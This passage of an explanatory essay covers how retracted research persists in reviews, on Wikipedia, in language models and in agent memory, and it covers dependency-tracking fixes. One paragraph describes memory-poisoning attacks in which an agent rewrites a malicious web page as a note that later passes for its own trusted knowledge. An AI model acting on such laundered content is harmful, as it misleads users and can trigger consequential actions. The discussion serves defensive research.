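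So about four in five analyses kept their direction and significance, much as item 4 survived the loss of the forum post. The size of the effect sometimes changed a lot, though. Other analyses had little evidence left. In a comparison of two drugs for nausea after surgery, only 3 of 19 trials remained, and the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared.

A total of 157 guideline documents had used reviews whose conclusions changed substantially, but not all of them necessarily gave bad advice. One that drew on the nausea review, for example, had not used the affected result.

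Authors seldom correct reviews that included retracted trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the share corrected at 5%. Alison Avenell's team emailed people who had written reviews and guidelines that included such trials. According to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023), just over half replied, and most of those were unsure how to proceed. Intelligence recall notices have to tell recipients what to do, and similar instructions might have helped here.

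Wikipedia's editors can change an article within minutes of a retraction, but only if they notice it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English site. Editors had added 51.5% before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a warning. The study did not count warnings that appeared only in the reference list, so some readers who checked the list would have learned of the retraction sooner.

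Wikipedia editors tended to correct a citation of a retracted paper faster once a program called RetractionBot had flagged it, and more slowly when many other papers cited the same work. An automatic warning depends on a complete list of retractions. One Wikipedia citation template alerts readers when a cited paper is marked as retracted in Wikidata, a sister database. Rogue Scholar's *Retracted articles cited in Wikipedia* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Wikidata had marked about 22,000 papers as retracted, while the Retraction Watch database listed over 60,000.

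### Language models and withdrawn evidence

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so a later retraction cannot affect that training. Even earlier retractions may have little effect. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked about their status. Without web access, the models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases.

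In the same test, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other articles, so they seem to have answered "no" almost by default. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. Thelwall did not test whether the models would rely on the retracted findings when answering a medical question, but a model that treats a retracted article as valid has no basis for discounting its findings.

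A model that has just read a withdrawal notice can overcorrect and discard a conclusion that still has support. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) describes a test in which ten open-weight models had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had both. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority, but B was still the right choice because of its score.

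The models had all chosen correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they kept their answer in only 46.7% of the cases where it was still right, although they switched correctly in 93.1% of the cases that called for a different answer. Writing out brief reasoning raised the first figure to 74.5%. Some responses apparently took the notice to mean that the candidate had been ruled out, which is an easy misreading of "withdraw".

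The pattern did not hold on one of three other sets of problems, where models that answered directly did worse when the answer should have changed. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. Still, telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved their direct answers by only about 3 percentage points on average when the conclusion should have stood. Where the dependencies are recorded, it is safer to let ordinary software work out which conclusions still hold.

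### Truth-maintenance systems

Computer scientists had automated this bookkeeping by 1979, when Jon Doyle described a *truth-maintenance system*, a program that stores each belief with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs that support it. A belief is labeled "in" if at least one justification holds and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the program follows the links to every belief that depended on it and updates the labels.

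Doyle's program also rejected circular support, so it would not keep two beliefs that depended only on each other. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that stores, for each belief, the sets of assumptions that are sufficient to support it, as in the Veramoor example.

The older systems got their justifications from programs that applied explicit rules and could record which premises they used. A language model keeps no such record of why it wrote a sentence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a truth-maintenance system for an agent's memory. Their benchmark supplied the links between memories, so it tested whether a change would reach the right memories but not whether an agent could find the links itself. Without the step that passes changes along, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance.

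In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, addressed the problem of finding links. They simulated long histories in which an agent checks software before publishing it and remembers the results. In one history, a library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice revoking the key, which doesn't name the model or the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library, without mentioning the model or the key. The agent's memory still contains an accurate record that the library once passed.

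An agent running on GPT-6 Luna with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that depended on something earlier that had failed. The rate fell to 0.3% when the memory recorded what each result depended on and a program marked a result as unsettled whenever something it depended on had failed. This took 37% fewer checks than rechecking everything. Discarding every earlier result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than tracking dependencies.

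The low rate depended on complete links. It came from histories in which users stated each dependency in the same session as the check. When they stated it in a separate session, the rate rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on the order. The agent wrongly published 1 of 370 items with a complete recorded chain and 40 of 81 items with a missing link.

An agent also has to recognize a recall. In a test with real security advisories for software libraries, users sometimes mentioned an advisory only in passing. When they did, both kinds of memory left most of the affected versions marked as sound, and the agent published two-thirds of the versions the advisories directly covered.

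### Cleaning up after real retractions

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) tested withdrawal using papers that journals had actually retracted. Claude Sonnet built a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. The graph also contained 59 summaries and thousands of links inferred from the facts. Existing systems typically respond to a retraction by deleting only the facts taken directly from the paper. In this graph, that reduced the share of searches that returned contaminated material from 32.2% to 28.0%.

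Choudhary therefore had the model write a "receipt" for each item it created, listing the sets of evidence that would each be enough to support it. Software then deleted every item with no intact set, which took milliseconds and cut the contaminated share to 0.8%. Deleting every summary that had used a retracted paper as well, regardless of its receipt, cut the share to 0.4%.

The receipts for summaries were unreliable. Of the six affected summaries that Choudhary could classify, four had receipts that wrongly marked them as still supported. This happened largely because each receipt covered a whole summary, so evidence for one sentence could keep all of it marked as supported. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts agreed with Choudhary's test in all the cases where the test gave a clear result after the real retractions, and in 88% after a different kind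 of deletion.

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would also change much that is unrelated to them. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, almost five times as many as changed when Choudhary left out the retracted papers.

On this graph, the cruder rule of deleting everything that drew on a retracted paper did nearly as well as the receipts. It left no contaminated searches and lost at most 1.6% of the results that should have remained. Tracking alternative support would matter more where many conclusions also rest on another source.

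To decide which items should be kept, Choudhary showed the model the remaining evidence and asked it five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. A claim the model had learned in training could therefore pass even if no remaining paper supported it. Human judges could catch such cases, but Choudhary has not yet run a test with them.

### Logs, origins and copies elsewhere

A log can list every document an agent opened, but the agent may not have relied on all of them, and *MemShift* (2026) notes that such a record only approximates what a memory depends on. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the agent's own citations may cover only part of the history behind a memory. The full log is the safer starting point for a recall because it is more likely to include too much than too little. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, proposes a design requirement, which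 it did not test, that logs also connect each retrieved memory to its original source and to the claims and actions it influenced.

Summaries can hide where a memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example in which an agent rewrites a malicious web page as a note, which later looks like the agent's own knowledge. Louck's software records whether each memory came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, however often the agent rewrites it. Such a memory cannot lead to a payment or another consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support the memory or the user approves the action.

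Across eight models, attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against Louck's. That zero success rate follows largely from the design, which assumes that the software labels every origin correctly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory library with a similar rule, under which derived content is trusted no more than its least trusted source. The library's first outside user had come across the same problem with summaries in a real mailbox.

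Louck tested protection against attacks but did not test withdrawing claims. An origin label that records only the category of a source cannot be used to find the memories that came from a particular retracted paper. A false report from a trusted tool would also remain trusted until someone withdrew it. The software restricts actions rather than statements, so an agent could still tell a user that Veramoor dates from 1204, provided it gave the source.

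These systems can correct only the records their operator controls. Once a pipeline has published its history of Veramoor, the operator no longer knows who has read it, and a search engine may keep showing an old copy. An agent with a corrected memory could then find the year again, as the false claim about Dave Gorman returned to Wikipedia after someone deleted it. Keeping the withdrawn claim on file, with the reason for its withdrawal, might help the agent recognize it. *PACMI* already keeps outdated records for questions about the past, but its benchmark did not test whether those records stop a claim from coming back.

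A model's weights are the hardest copy to correct because they contain no separate entry for Veramoor's date that a program could delete. Researchers are developing methods to remove the influence of particular training data, but none of these experiments used them. A more practical precaution is to have software look up every cited paper in a retraction database before an agent relies on the paper. Such a check could have warned the people who wrote the 324 medical reviews that appeared after a retraction. To catch the Irish shop's mistake, the software would also have to look up the references of the article the shop cited.
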